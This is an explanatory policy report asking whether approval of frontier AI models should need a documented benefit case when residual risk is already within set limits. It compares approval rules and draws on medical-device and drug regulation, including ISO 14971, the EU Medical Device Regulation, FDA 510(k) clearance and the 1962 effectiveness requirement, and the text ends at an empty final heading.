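# Should approval of frontier AI require a separate case for benefit when the risks are already acceptable?

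## What a benefit case is, and four ways an approval rule can treat benefits

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a developer deploys one (makes it available to the public, selected customers or its own staff), it usually tests whether the model could help someone acquire a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and whether the model might escape human control. It then adds safeguards and tests again. The question in this report is whether approval should also require a case for the model's benefits when every remaining risk is within limits that the developer or a regulator set beforehand.

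Approval systems differ on whether they require a case for benefit. American law makes a drug company prove that a medicine is both safe and effective, while most AI developers' published frameworks consider only risk. "Approval" here covers both a regulator's licence and a company's own decision to release a model, because AI companies mostly make that decision themselves.

### The terms

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. A risk limit, which the paper calls a risk threshold, is the highest level of residual risk that counts as acceptable, set in advance. Older industries often express this limit as a number. The US aviation regulator, for instance, wants failures that would prevent continued safe flight and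 landing to happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a different form of limit, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

A limit on an increase in risk comes close to a limit on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds given the other models and tools that people can already get. If a free model already gives a criminal the same instructions, a new model that also gives them adds little risk. The same reasoning applies to benefit, though people apply it there less often. A model that only repeats what others offer adds little benefit, so a developer who weighs marginal risk against total benefit is measuring them against different baselines.

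A safety case is the usual document for showing that a risk is within its limit. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It has four parts: the scope in which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. One objective in their illustrative sketch is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The system is presumed unsafe at the start, and the developer has to argue that it is safe enough.

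British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They think AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the practice. Safety engineers build the case from the first design decisions to decommissioning, whereas AI safety cases mostly consist of a claim, made at release, that testers found nothing bad. If they are right, the risk figure used in any approval decision for an AI model is less reliable than the term "safety case" suggests.

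A benefit case is the counterpart to a safety case. It is a documented argument, with evidence, that a product does enough good to justify its residual risk. It could have the same four parts as a safety case. The scope would state who will use the model and for what, the objective would be that the good exceeds the risk, and the evidence would come from trials or records of use instead of attempts to misuse the model. Buhl and colleagues' template has no place for any of this, so a developer could complete it even for a model that had no use.

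### Four rules and four products

Write R for a product's residual risk, B for its benefit and T for the risk limit. An approval rule can then take one of four forms:

- Risk-only rule: approve if R ≤ T.
- Exception rule: approve if R ≤ T; if R > T, approve only if B > R.
- Two-condition rule: approve only if R ≤ T and B > R.
- Weighing rule: approve if B > R, with no fixed limit.

ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, works roughly like the exception rule. In the following example, T is 10 and there are four products.

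| Product | R | B | Risk-only | Exception | Two-condition | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 50 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| X | 2 | 1 | approve | approve | reject | reject |
| Y | 30 | 80 | reject | approve | reject | approve |
| Z | 30 | 10 | reject | reject | reject | reject |

The table uses only two tests, R ≤ T and B > R. The risk-only rule applies the first and the weighing rule applies the second. The exception rule approves products that pass either test, so it approves the most, while the two-condition rule requires both and approves the fewest. All four rules give the same result for W and Z. Product Y raises the important but separate question of whether a large benefit can justify exceeding the risk limit. The dispute over a separate benefit requirement is about product X, which has a low risk and an even lower benefit.

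If B is never below zero, the net loss from a product within the limit, R − B, can never exceed T. For X, the net loss is 1. The lower T is, the less the public can lose from a useless product that stays under it, so a strict limit by itself narrows the dispute. But the limit applies to each product separately. A regulator who approves a hundred copies of X has accepted a net loss of 100, ten times the limit for any one of them, and the risk-only rule has no step that would reveal that total.

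### What the example takes for granted

The table works because R and B are in the same unit, which is seldom true in practice. Regulators do sometimes build such a unit. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, said it used about £1 million as the value of preventing one death when it compared the costs and gains of safety measures. When such valuations were not possible, it relied on qualitative estimates. The conversion is much harder for a frontier model, where a very small chance of mass death may have to be weighed against millions of hours of saved office work and perhaps some faster medical research. Without a common unit, "B > R" is a judgement that someone has to make and defend. The risk-only rule has the practical advantage of not needing the conversion, because R and T are both quantities of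 risk.

The example also treats R as known. Koessler and colleagues call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, so they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which state what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards. An approver who finds a model below such a threshold infers from its capabilities that R ≤ T, but does not learn R itself. If the true risk of W and X were 8 instead of 2, both would still be within the limit and W would still be clearly worth having, but the net loss from X would rise from 1 to 7.

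Benefits may also have influenced the choice of T. Koessler and colleagues note that benefits are the key consideration when someone chooses how much risk is acceptable. A defender of the risk-only rule can therefore fairly say that it does not ignore benefits, because whoever set T weighed them once for the whole class of products. This is a good reply for a typical product in the class, but a weaker one for X, which is approved because of the benefits other products provide. The reply also assumes that someone did weigh the benefits when setting T, which an outsider can check only if the reasoning is public.

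### Whether a risk can be acceptable by itself

Long before frontier AI, risk researchers argued about whether "acceptable risk" makes sense on its own. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Baruch Fischhoff and four co-authors concluded that acceptable-risk problems are decisions between alternatives, so the answer depends on which alternatives are available and what people value. They therefore wrote that there is "no single all-purpose number" for the risk a society accepts. They also held that choosing a method is political, because each method favours certain interests. The same five people wrote the book *Acceptable Risk* (1981).

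Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, a later article with the same title as the book, uses driving as an example. A person who drives somewhere accepts the risk of a crash as part of a trip that is worth making. The same person may take a higher risk to pass a slow car, or avoid a lower one by staying put until well after the bars close. No fixed level of risk explains all three choices. Each time, the driver accepts an option, and the risk comes with it. On this view, a regulator who declares only that the risk is within the threshold (R ≤ T) has answered just part of the question, because a level of risk that is acceptable for one option may be too high for another.

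Fischhoff aimed this at what he called risk-only philosophies. A common standard of that kind limits the lifetime risk of death for someone living at a plant's boundary to, say, one in a million. It does not distinguish between a middle-aged worker who chose to live by the gate for the cheap housing and short commute, and a child who gets nothing in return for the same risk and whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived.

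Fischhoff's remedy goes further than any of the four rules. He argued that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. The B and R in the table are totals. Suppose all 50 units of benefit from product W go to its customers and both units of risk fall on people who never use it. W easily passes the two-condition rule but fails Fischhoff's test, unless its makers lower the risk to those people or compensate them.

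Fischhoff himself set out much of the case for the other side. A fixed level gives designers a clear target. Regulators can settle the value disputes once, when they write the standard, and leave the checking to technical staff. The public can judge how well the standard protects it without learning the engineering. He allowed that a single level for all technologies would be defensible if society had made a principled decision to ignore everything else. A supporter of the risk-only rule for AI could accept that condition and argue that society should make that decision.

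### Risks too small to need a reason

Some risks may be so small that asking for a justification is a waste of effort. Lawyers and risk analysts call such risks *de minimis*. The British version is the "broadly acceptable" band, the lowest of three in HSE's risk framework. HSE would rule out risks in the top band whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. People tolerate risks in the middle band to secure benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that those responsible keep the risks as low as reasonably practicable. People generally regard risks in the lowest band as insignificant and adequately controlled.

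For a member of the public, HSE's guideline figures put the line between tolerable and unacceptable risk at a one in 10,000 chance of death a year, and the line between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk at one in a million. The framework is still in use. In June 2025 HSE said that it was moving the text to web pages and did not intend to change the principles, and the same idea is central to the nuclear regulator ONR's own decisions.

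For risks in the bottom band, HSE said it would not usually require further action unless reasonably practicable measures to reduce them are available. That concerns precautions and leaves open whether the activity does any good. HSE also cited benefits when defending the one-in-a-million line. It pointed out that electricity carries a risk of death of about that size and saves many more lives than it takes, through heating, lighting and life-support machines. The standard British example of a risk too small to worry about is therefore also a product with a very large B, so it looks like W and we can learn little about X from it.

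Fischhoff distrusted the argument that a risk is acceptable because people seem to ignore it. They may not know about the risk, may have no way to object to it, or may tolerate it because of a benefit. He still included a floor in his own proposal, in which regulators would first screen out risks that people, once properly informed, would accept with no compensating benefit. Regulators would weigh only risks above that floor against benefits, and a rough estimate of the benefit might be enough for very small risks.

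If F is the floor, his procedure approves a technology when R ≤ F or B > R, taken person by person. Formally, this is the exception rule with F in place of T, so he and a supporter of the risk-only rule differ largely over how high the line should be. If F is 1 in the example, product X, with a risk of 2, needs a benefit above 2 and fails. If F is 10, X passes without any check of its benefit. HSE's two lines for the public are a factor of 100 apart, and a company that calls its model's residual risk "acceptable" could have either in mind. Dropping the benefit question is easy to defend below the lower line but hard to defend just under the upper one, because HSE itself tolerates risks there for the benefit they bring.

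The lower line is also hard to apply to frontier AI because it limits the risk to each individual, not the total number of deaths. A one-in-a-million annual risk of death looks trivial for a factory with a few thousand neighbours, but a widely used model could expose nearly everyone. Across eight billion people, that risk comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year. HSE knew that low individual risks can add up to a total that society rejects, so it separately proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site should be no likelier than one in 5,000 a year. The sample objective from Buhl and colleagues is one in ten million a year for 1,000 deaths, which is one two-thousandth of HSE's probability for an accident at least twenty times as deadly. If a developer could demonstrate a figure like that, almost any real benefit would outweigh the remaining risk and a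 benefit case would be close to a formality, but it is unclear whether anyone can demonstrate it for a frontier model.

### Working, outweighing and being needed

People who ask for proof of benefit can mean three different things, and arguments about approval often go wrong because the two sides have different meanings in mind.

They may want proof that the product is effective, meaning that it achieves the result claimed for it in the people and conditions it is intended for. They may want proof that the good outweighs the harm, which is the test B > R in the rules above. Or they may want proof that the product is needed, meaning that nothing already available would do the job as well.

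A product can meet any one of these and fail another. A sleeping pill may reliably put people to sleep but poison enough of them that it does more harm than good and should not be on sale. A tenth painkiller may work as well as the nine already in the shops and do more good than harm, but nobody needs it. An experimental treatment for an otherwise untreatable disease may be desperately needed and not work at all.

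For an AI model that writes software, high scores on realistic programming tests could show that it works, but only for the tasks tested. They would not show that its good outweighs its harm or that it is needed. Weighing good against harm would require estimating what users gain and comparing that with the residual risk, including the risk from uses unrelated to programming. Showing need would require comparing the model with those programmers already have.

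A benefit case, as defined above, must show that a product's benefits outweigh its risks. This normally requires some proof that the product works, but not proof that it is needed. For example, a product with R 2 and B 45 that does the same job as W would pass all four rules. A regulator would reject it only under an additional need test, which it would fail because W does the job slightly better at the same risk.

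Fischhoff and colleagues' argument tends to support that additional test. If accepting a risk is always a choice between alternatives, then the available substitutes belong among the alternatives, and "better than nothing" is too easy a standard. Someone who wants only the two-condition rule for frontier AI has to explain why a regulator should compare only approving the model with not approving it. One reasonable explanation is that a need test would tend to protect whichever company came first and would require a regulator to predict which of several similar models people will find useful. But these are policy reasons, and they do not follow from the idea that risks are acceptable only for the sake of benefits.

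## Medical devices: the ISO 14971 standard against European and US law

A long dispute over medical devices concerned cases like Product X, which has low risk and even lower benefit. The question was whether manufacturers still had to weigh a device's risks against its benefits when the device met all its risk limits. The 2007 edition of the ISO 14971 standard implied that they did not, but the European Commission held that European law always required it.

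The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published the standard in 2000 and revised it in 2007 and 2019. ISO confirmed the 2019 edition in March 2025, so it remains current. The standard applies to every kind of medical device, including software and laboratory tests, from first design to disposal. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix the level, so the manufacturer chooses T in the notation used earlier.

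### From the risk criteria to the overall judgement

Before anyone estimates a risk, top management adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the project team turns it into criteria for the device. Jos van Vroonhoven, who worked for Philips and led the group that wrote the 2019 edition of the standard, explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that these criteria have to reflect regulations, international standards, current good practice and the known concerns of people with a stake in the device. Companies often use a grid of probability against severity, in which some cells count as negligible and others as unacceptable, but he warns that a grid alone is not enough.

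The team then describes the intended use and the misuse it can reasonably foresee, lists what could go wrong, and estimates each risk separately. It can split the probability of harm into two factors, P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the chance that a dangerous situation arises and P2 is the chance that it then injures someone. If an infusion pump's alarm fails in one treatment out of 10,000, and one failure in 20 injures the patient, the probability of injury is one in 200,000 per treatment.

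If a risk fails the criteria, the manufacturer has to reduce it, in a set order of preference. A safer design comes first, then protective measures such as shields and alarms, then warnings and training. The manufacturer then estimates the remaining risk and compares it with the criteria again.

The manufacturer first considers benefits under clause 7.4, and only for a remaining risk that fails the criteria and that it cannot practicably reduce further. It may then gather data and literature to find out whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh that risk. If they do not, it must change the device, restrict its use (for example, by excluding vulnerable patients) or give up the project. Risks that meet the criteria do not go through this step, so for individual risks the standard follows the exception rule.

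In *ISO 14971:2019*, Edwin Bills (2021), a member of the ISO group for more than 20 years, gives the extreme example of an early mechanical heart with a mortality rate of 40%. That rate was unacceptable by itself, but mortality without the device was 70%, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it. Less than a year later, a competitor released a heart with a mortality rate of 30%, and the first manufacturer had to withdraw its product until it could match the competitor's. Bills cites no source for these figures, so the example is safer to use as an illustration than as history. The first heart was cleared on the same grounds as product Y, because a very large benefit justified a very large risk. Its own risk and its effect on patients had not changed when it was withdrawn, but it was now being compared with a better heart instead of with no device.

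Under clause 8, the manufacturer must evaluate the overall residual risk, meaning all the remaining risks taken together, "in relation to the benefits of the intended use". This applies to every device, including one whose individual risks all met the criteria. Van Vroonhoven's reason for this step is that several small risks can combine into an unexpectedly big one. He told Medtech Insight's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard* that a company that accepts too many small risks may end up "dying by a thousand cuts".

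The phrase "in relation to" is looser than "outweighed by". The company writes its own criteria for the overall risk, and they can differ from the criteria for individual risks. The company is applying the weighing rule if its criteria require only that benefits exceed the total risk, and the two-condition rule if they also cap the total risk. Bills reads the clause to mean that the benefit should outweigh the risk, which is the natural reading, but the wording leaves a company some room to write lenient criteria.

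The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 was the first to define benefit, which it limits to positive effects on a person's health, patient management or public health. The manufacturer's revenue and the owner's enjoyment of the device do not count. This narrow definition makes benefits easier to weigh against risks than they would be for a general-purpose product, because both mostly concern health.

The weighing of benefit against risk also continues after the device goes on sale. Manufacturers have to collect information about the device and its alternatives, and act if its benefits no longer outweigh its overall risk. A device can therefore fail that test later because doctors find that it helps less than the trials suggested, even if it causes no more injuries than expected.

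### The 2007 wording and the European reply

Under the 2007 edition, the manufacturer first compared the overall risk with the criteria in its own plan. If the risk did not meet them, the manufacturer "may gather and review data and literature" to determine whether medical benefits outweighed it. The edition did not instruct manufacturers to do this if the risk met the criteria. An explanatory annex added that the standard did not require a risk-benefit analysis for every risk. The 2007 edition therefore applied the exception rule both to individual risks and to the device as a whole.

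In October 2010 a broad majority voted to keep that edition unchanged. One month later the European Commission formally objected to the European version of the standard. The objection mattered because, under European product law, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the law's general requirements that the standard covers. If the standard demands less than the law, manufacturers can be presumed to comply without doing everything the law requires.

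The European standards body CEN responded in *Medical devices* (2012), better known as EN ISO 14971:2012. CEN left the standard's own clauses unchanged and added annexes on how they differed from three European directives. The annex for Directive 93/42/EEC, which covered most devices, lists seven "content deviations". The fourth, which concerns this section's question, quotes the 2007 clauses and then states that under the directive "an overall risk-benefit analysis must take place in any case", regardless of the manufacturer's criteria.

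The reason lies in how the directive defined an acceptable risk. Section 1 of its first annex allowed risks only if they were acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety. A manufacturer could not call a risk acceptable without weighing it against the benefits, because that weighing was part of what made a risk acceptable. Under the second deviation, manufacturers therefore may not apply any acceptability criteria before they have applied the directive's own tests. Under the first, they must include even negligible risks in the weighing.

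This is close to Fischhoff's argument that people never accept a risk on its own, only an option that carries it, except that here the idea had legal force. A limit that the seller chooses also has a practical weakness. NAMSA's *Effective Implementation of EN ISO 14971 Medical Device Risk Management Standard* claims that most device manufacturers pick arbitrary thresholds, often a cut-off on a numerical scale, instead of comparing their device with similar ones or doing a preliminary risk-benefit analysis. NAMSA is a consultancy that sells help with these rules, and it offers no survey to support the claim. But the 2007 edition of the standard would not have prevented the practice.

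Industry and its certifiers disliked the annexes. Some notified bodies, the private organisations that check many devices before sale in Europe, joined with trade associations to write the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). They objected mainly to a related requirement that manufacturers reduce every risk "as far as possible" without regard to cost. Taken literally, they argued, this gave manufacturers no point at which to stop and could make devices too expensive for some patients. They also cited a passage in the directive's preamble that allowed for technical and economic considerations.

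The working group proposed a compromise on benefits. Manufacturers would analyse benefit against an individual risk only if that risk failed their criteria and they could not reduce it further, but they would analyse benefit against the overall risk in every case. The group thus resisted the annexes on individual risks but accepted them on the device as a whole. The Commission did not accept the paper, so it never had official standing. The group was also hardly neutral, since it included employees of Philips, Siemens and Roche. That makes its concession on the overall analysis more telling, because it had good reason to oppose the requirement if it thought it unworkable.

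### One device under both readings

A hypothetical belt treats back pain with a mild electric current and a heating pad. Its manufacturer estimates three risks, measuring the harm in days of ill health per 1,000 patients a year.

| Risk | Patients harmed per 1,000 | Days of ill health for each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin irritation | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Burns from the heating pad | 3 | 15 | 45 |
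| Late diagnosis of another illness | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| All three | | | 80 |

The manufacturer's criteria allow 50 days of ill health for any one risk and 100 for all risks together, and the belt meets both limits. In a trial, the belt spares 1,000 patients a total of 60 days of pain a year compared with a dummy belt. For simplicity, we count a day of pain as a day of ill health.

Under the 2007 reading, the belt met every limit, so it can go on sale without anyone having to look at the trial. Patients lose 20 more days than they gain for every 1,000 users, which amounts to a net loss of 1,000 days a year with 50,000 users.

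On the European reading, the manufacturer has to compare 80 days of harm with 60 days of relief, so the belt fails. The manufacturer would probably improve the belt rather than abandon it. Suppose the heating pad causes all 45 days of burns but provides only 10 of the 60 days of relief. Without the pad, the harm falls to 35 days and the relief to 50, so the belt passes. The manufacturer had no reason to look for this improvement while it checked only the limits, because 45 days of burns was below the limit of 50.

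Each of the belt's individual risks, at 25, 45 and 10, is smaller than its whole benefit of 60. If all the risks added together are smaller than the benefit, each must be smaller too, so comparing them one by one with the whole benefit cannot catch anything that the overall analysis misses. An individual analysis is useful only if it compares a risk with the benefit of the part that causes it, such as 45 days of burns with 10 days of relief.

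The original belt would have failed on risk alone if the overall limit had been 50 instead of 100, so a defender of the 2007 approach could say that the limits were too high. But the manufacturer would need to know that 50 was the right limit for this belt, and the obvious way to find out is to look at what the belt does for patients. A limit of 50 would also be far too low for a mechanical heart.

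Real files seldom contain calculations like these. Bills writes that benefit has too many independent factors to express as a single number, and that evaluators explain their judgement in prose. He recommends a team that includes doctors with current experience of the device and risk specialists from outside the project. The European requirement therefore makes someone write down a comparison and defend it, but the comparison may still be wrong. Neither NAMSA nor the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group names a device that failed at this step alone.

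### What the 2019 edition and the new Regulation changed

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 replaced the two-step test of overall risk with the single evaluation against benefits in clause 8. Van Vroonhoven criticises the old version for not making clear which criteria applied at the first step or whether manufacturers could consider benefits there. In his earlier interview with Medtech Insight about the draft, he still said that a manufacturer could do a benefit-risk analysis of the overall risk when that risk was unacceptable. The published clause, as Bills quotes it, does not limit the evaluation against benefits to cases where the risk is unacceptable.

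The result has the same structure as the 2014 compromise. The manufacturer weighs benefit against an individual risk only when that risk fails the criteria, but always weighs benefit against the overall risk. Van Vroonhoven was a member of the working group that proposed the compromise. The international standard thus moved to the European position that even a low-risk device needs a benefit analysis.

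European law changed as well. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation, replaced the directive and has applied since May 2021. Four of its provisions matter here:

- Article 2(24) defines a benefit-risk determination as the analysis of all assessments of benefit and risk that may be relevant to using the device for its intended purpose. The definition has no exemption for risks that have already met a company's criteria.
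- Section 1 of Annex I requires devices to be safe and effective. Their risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient and compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety.
- Section 2 explains "as far as possible". Manufacturers must reduce risks until a further reduction would worsen the balance of benefit and risk.
- Section 8 requires manufacturers to minimise all known and foreseeable risks and side effects, which must also be acceptable when weighed against the benefits the device delivers in normal use.

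Of the four approval rules, the two-condition rule fits section 1 best. One condition involves benefits, while the other, a high level of protection, does not mention them. This second condition is much vaguer than a numerical limit, and regulators interpret it in light of what medicine can currently achieve, so a device for dying patients can meet it at a level of risk that would be unacceptable for a thermometer.

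Section 2 also uses benefit to determine when manufacturers can stop making a device safer. If a weaker current in the belt would prevent 10 days of skin irritation but take away 25 days of pain relief, the manufacturer need not weaken the current. This partly addresses the 2014 complaint that the duty has no end point. Manufacturers still cannot stop merely because the next safety measure costs money.

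Specialists still disagree about how closely the standard matches the law. Van Vroonhoven says no content deviations remain, while NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR* says most do. On NAMSA's reading, European manufacturers have to weigh every individual risk, however small, against benefit, and cannot stop reducing a risk just because it has become acceptable. NAMSA reports that notified bodies often fault files that lack these individual analyses.

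The European amendment to ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), which CEN issued in December 2021, supports NAMSA on the point that a manufacturer's policy on acceptable risk has to comply with the Regulation's own requirements, including sections 1, 2 and 8. NAMSA adds that following the standard creates no presumption that a device meets sections 1 and 2. A European manufacturer therefore cannot rely on the standard for the benefit test and has to satisfy the law directly. The phrase "any risks" in section 1 could mean each risk or all of them together, but the difference matters less than it may seem, for the arithmetical reason above. Both sides accept that the overall analysis is compulsory.

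### Products with no medical purpose

The Regulation also covers some products that have no medical purpose but resemble medical devices in how they work and the injuries they can cause. Annex XVI lists these products, which include coloured contact lenses that do not correct vision, dermal fillers, liposuction equipment, and lasers for removing hair or tattoos.

For these products, section 9 of Annex I changes the meaning of sections 1 and 8, which would otherwise require a comparison of risks with benefits. Under section 9, a product used as intended must present either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection for people's safety and health. The Regulation thus contains a risk-only rule alongside its general requirement to weigh benefits.

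The most likely reason is that there would be no benefit to weigh against the risks. Sections 1 and 8 refer to benefits for patients or users, which device law measures in terms of health. Someone who wears lenses to change the colour of their eyes gains no health benefit, so even a tiny risk of infection would fail the comparison. The legislators could have banned the lenses or counted appearance as a benefit, but they dropped the comparison instead.

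Whether this rule is stricter depends on the product. Suppose a lens carries a risk of 5 and the ceiling is 3. If the lens corrects poor sight and has a benefit of 40, it can pass under the ordinary rule. The same lens without the correction fails, however much its wearers like it. If the risk falls to 2, the cosmetic lens passes without anyone asking whether it is worth having. Section 9 doesn't give the ceiling as a number. It refers to the maximum acceptable risk "related to the product's use", which leaves some room to consider what the product is for when setting the level.

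Under this exception, the manufacturer must still prove that the product works, but not that its benefits outweigh its harms. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) explains that Article 61(9) of the Regulation replaces the duty to demonstrate a clinical benefit with a duty to demonstrate performance. For example, the manufacturer of a wrinkle filler must show that it smooths wrinkles. Manufacturers must also carry out clinical investigations unless they can justify relying on existing data from a similar medical device.

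Section 9 gives some support to a risk-only rule for frontier AI. It shows that European legislators, even in a law built around benefit, were willing to let people decide for themselves what a product was worth once its risk was low enough. But the risk of a coloured lens falls almost entirely on the person who chose to wear it, so the precedent is much weaker for a product that endangers people who never chose it.

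### American approval by weighing, and clearance by comparison

In the United States, ISO 14971 guides how companies manage risk, but FDA decides under federal statutes whether a device may go on sale. Before the 2019 edition came out, Medtech Insight reported that the agency strongly endorsed the standard but could not make manufacturers use it. FDA's revised quality rules, in force since February 2026, incorporate ISO 13485, a related standard that refers manufacturers to ISO 14971 for guidance.

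In the United States, the highest-risk devices, such as replacement heart valves, generally need premarket approval. The statute requires FDA to judge safety and effectiveness by weighing any probable benefit to health against any probable risk of injury or illness. FDA's regulations go further and include this comparison in the definition of safety: there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, given proper directions and warnings. ISO 14971, by contrast, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. An applicant for premarket approval therefore cannot show safety first and discuss benefit only if that fails, because FDA cannot find a device safe without considering its benefits.

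The FDA also requires reasonable assurance that the device is effective, meaning that it will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. The pain belt, with 60 days of benefit and 80 of harm, might meet this requirement but would fail the safety requirement.

The De Novo route is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable predecessor. Congress created it in 1997 because such devices would otherwise have fallen into the highest-risk class merely for being new. FDA again weighs probable benefit against probable risk, so the manufacturer has to make a case for benefit even when the risk is modest. Bills lists guidance from August 2019 that covers both premarket approval and De Novo requests. He notes that FDA's worked examples explain the conclusion in words and assign no overall number.

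Many more devices go through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the same statute. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer also has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

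If the predicate has benefit B0 and risk R0, and the new device has benefit B1 and risk R1, premarket approval requires that B1 > R1. Clearance requires, roughly, that B1 is at least B0 and R1 is no more than R0. A cleared device is therefore at least as worthwhile as its predicate, since B1 − R1 cannot be less than B0 − R0. If the predicate does more good than harm, so does the new device. But if the pain belt, with its net loss of 20 days, were already on the market, a copy with the same loss could be cleared. AI developers reason similarly when they argue that a model adds no marginal risk.

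The weak point is that nobody may ever have measured B0 − R0. When Congress began to require review of devices in 1976, it let most devices already on sale stay on the market and serve as predicates for later ones. A device cleared by comparison can then become a predicate itself, so the chain can go back decades to a product whose benefits no regulator had examined.

This was the main criticism in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a report that FDA commissioned from the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body. Its committee found that, with some exceptions, the 510(k) process was not designed to evaluate safety and effectiveness. It argued that more reviewers or better paperwork would not solve this as long as the test was equivalence to an earlier device. It advised FDA to put its effort into a new system that would provide reasonable assurance of safety and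 effectiveness throughout a device's life. The committee said that clearance did not provide the evidence to tell whether devices on the market were safe and effective, but it did not claim that they were dangerous or useless.

Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, replied on the day of publication that the agency believed the 510(k) process should not be eliminated, but was open to proposals for improving it. There is a reasonable case for keeping the process, since most cleared devices are minor variations on familiar products. A full trial of each new blood-pressure cuff would be expensive and teach doctors very little. This defence is strong where long use has shown that the original device helps patients, but continued sales alone are weak support for it.

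The 510(k) route still requires substantial equivalence, but FDA has adjusted how it works. In September 2018, Medtech Insight reported, the agency issued final guidance on benefit and risk for 510(k) devices whose technology differs from the predicate's. FDA therefore considers benefit when reviewing these devices, but by comparison with the predicate. Two months later it said that almost a fifth of 510(k) clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it considered publishing a list of such devices. In September 2023 it proposed guidance that would encourage manufacturers to choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

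European manufacturers can use equivalence too, but as a substitute for running their own trial. Under strict conditions, the Medical Device Regulation lets them use clinical data from an equivalent device. They must still conclude from those data that the new device's benefits outweigh its risks. A European manufacturer of the pain belt that relied on the older belt's trial results would therefore have to explain why 60 days of relief justified 80 days of harm. Its American competitor could avoid that question by pointing out that the older belt was no better.

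## Drugs: proof of effectiveness as a condition separate from safety

Before a new drug can reach American patients, its maker must show in clinical trials that it does what the label claims, however harmless it is. Being no worse than an older product, which was enough for the copied pain belt, is not enough for a new drug. Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962. From 1938 until then, federal law required only evidence of safety.

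### The laws of 1938 and 1962

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold an early antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to send FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could start selling the drug if FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days.

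On paper this was a risk-only rule. FDA's doctors sometimes asked whether a dangerous drug worked, because they could hardly call a toxic medicine safe unless it helped patients. They had no such reason to ask about a harmless drug. In practice, the agency applied something like the exception rule, and product X would have passed.

In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry, mainly about prices. Witnesses also complained that companies charged a great deal for new drugs that did not work or were no better than old ones. His bill was in trouble until the summer of 1962, when Americans learned about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October.

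Thalidomide is weak evidence for requiring proof of benefit, although people often cite it, because the problem was the drug's safety. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had already used the 1938 law to keep it largely out of the United States by refusing to accept the company's safety data as complete. The effectiveness requirement came from Senator Kefauver's complaint that patients were wasting their money.

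Before the 1962 law, a drug could be sold if FDA did not object. The law required FDA to approve each drug first, and required "substantial evidence" that the drug has its claimed effect. The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. FDA long read the plural "investigations" to require at least two trials. Since 1997, the law has let FDA accept one trial with confirming evidence.

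### What happened to the drugs already on sale

Congress also applied the new requirement to old drugs, including thousands that had reached the market since 1938 on safety alone. This gave FDA an unusual chance to measure what a safety-only rule had let through. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, whose 30 expert panels rated about 16,000 therapeutic claims on a scale from effective to ineffective. FDA then decided product by product, which took nearly two decades.

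By 1984 the programme covered 3,443 products. The FDA had found 2,225 of them effective and 1,051 not effective, a failure rate of 32% among the products it had decided on. The other 167 cases were still open.

A product failed if it lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, so the result does not mean that a third of American medicines were useless. Some companies let an old, unprofitable product go rather than pay for trials. Many of the failures were fixed combinations, in which one ingredient worked and another added nothing. The figure also counts products, and several companies might sell the same ingredient. Even so, a third is a large share for products that had all passed a safety review and that doctors were prescribing every day.

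One of the combinations was Upjohn's antibiotic Panalba, which contained tetracycline, a good antibiotic, and novobiocin, which caused allergic reactions and sometimes more serious harm. The experts found Panalba no more effective than tetracycline alone. Upjohn went to court, citing years of sales and the many doctors who liked the product. A federal appeals court ruled in 1970 that commercial success and wide acceptance among doctors were not by themselves substantial evidence of effectiveness, and the Supreme Court upheld FDA's general approach in 1973.

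### Why effectiveness is a condition of its own

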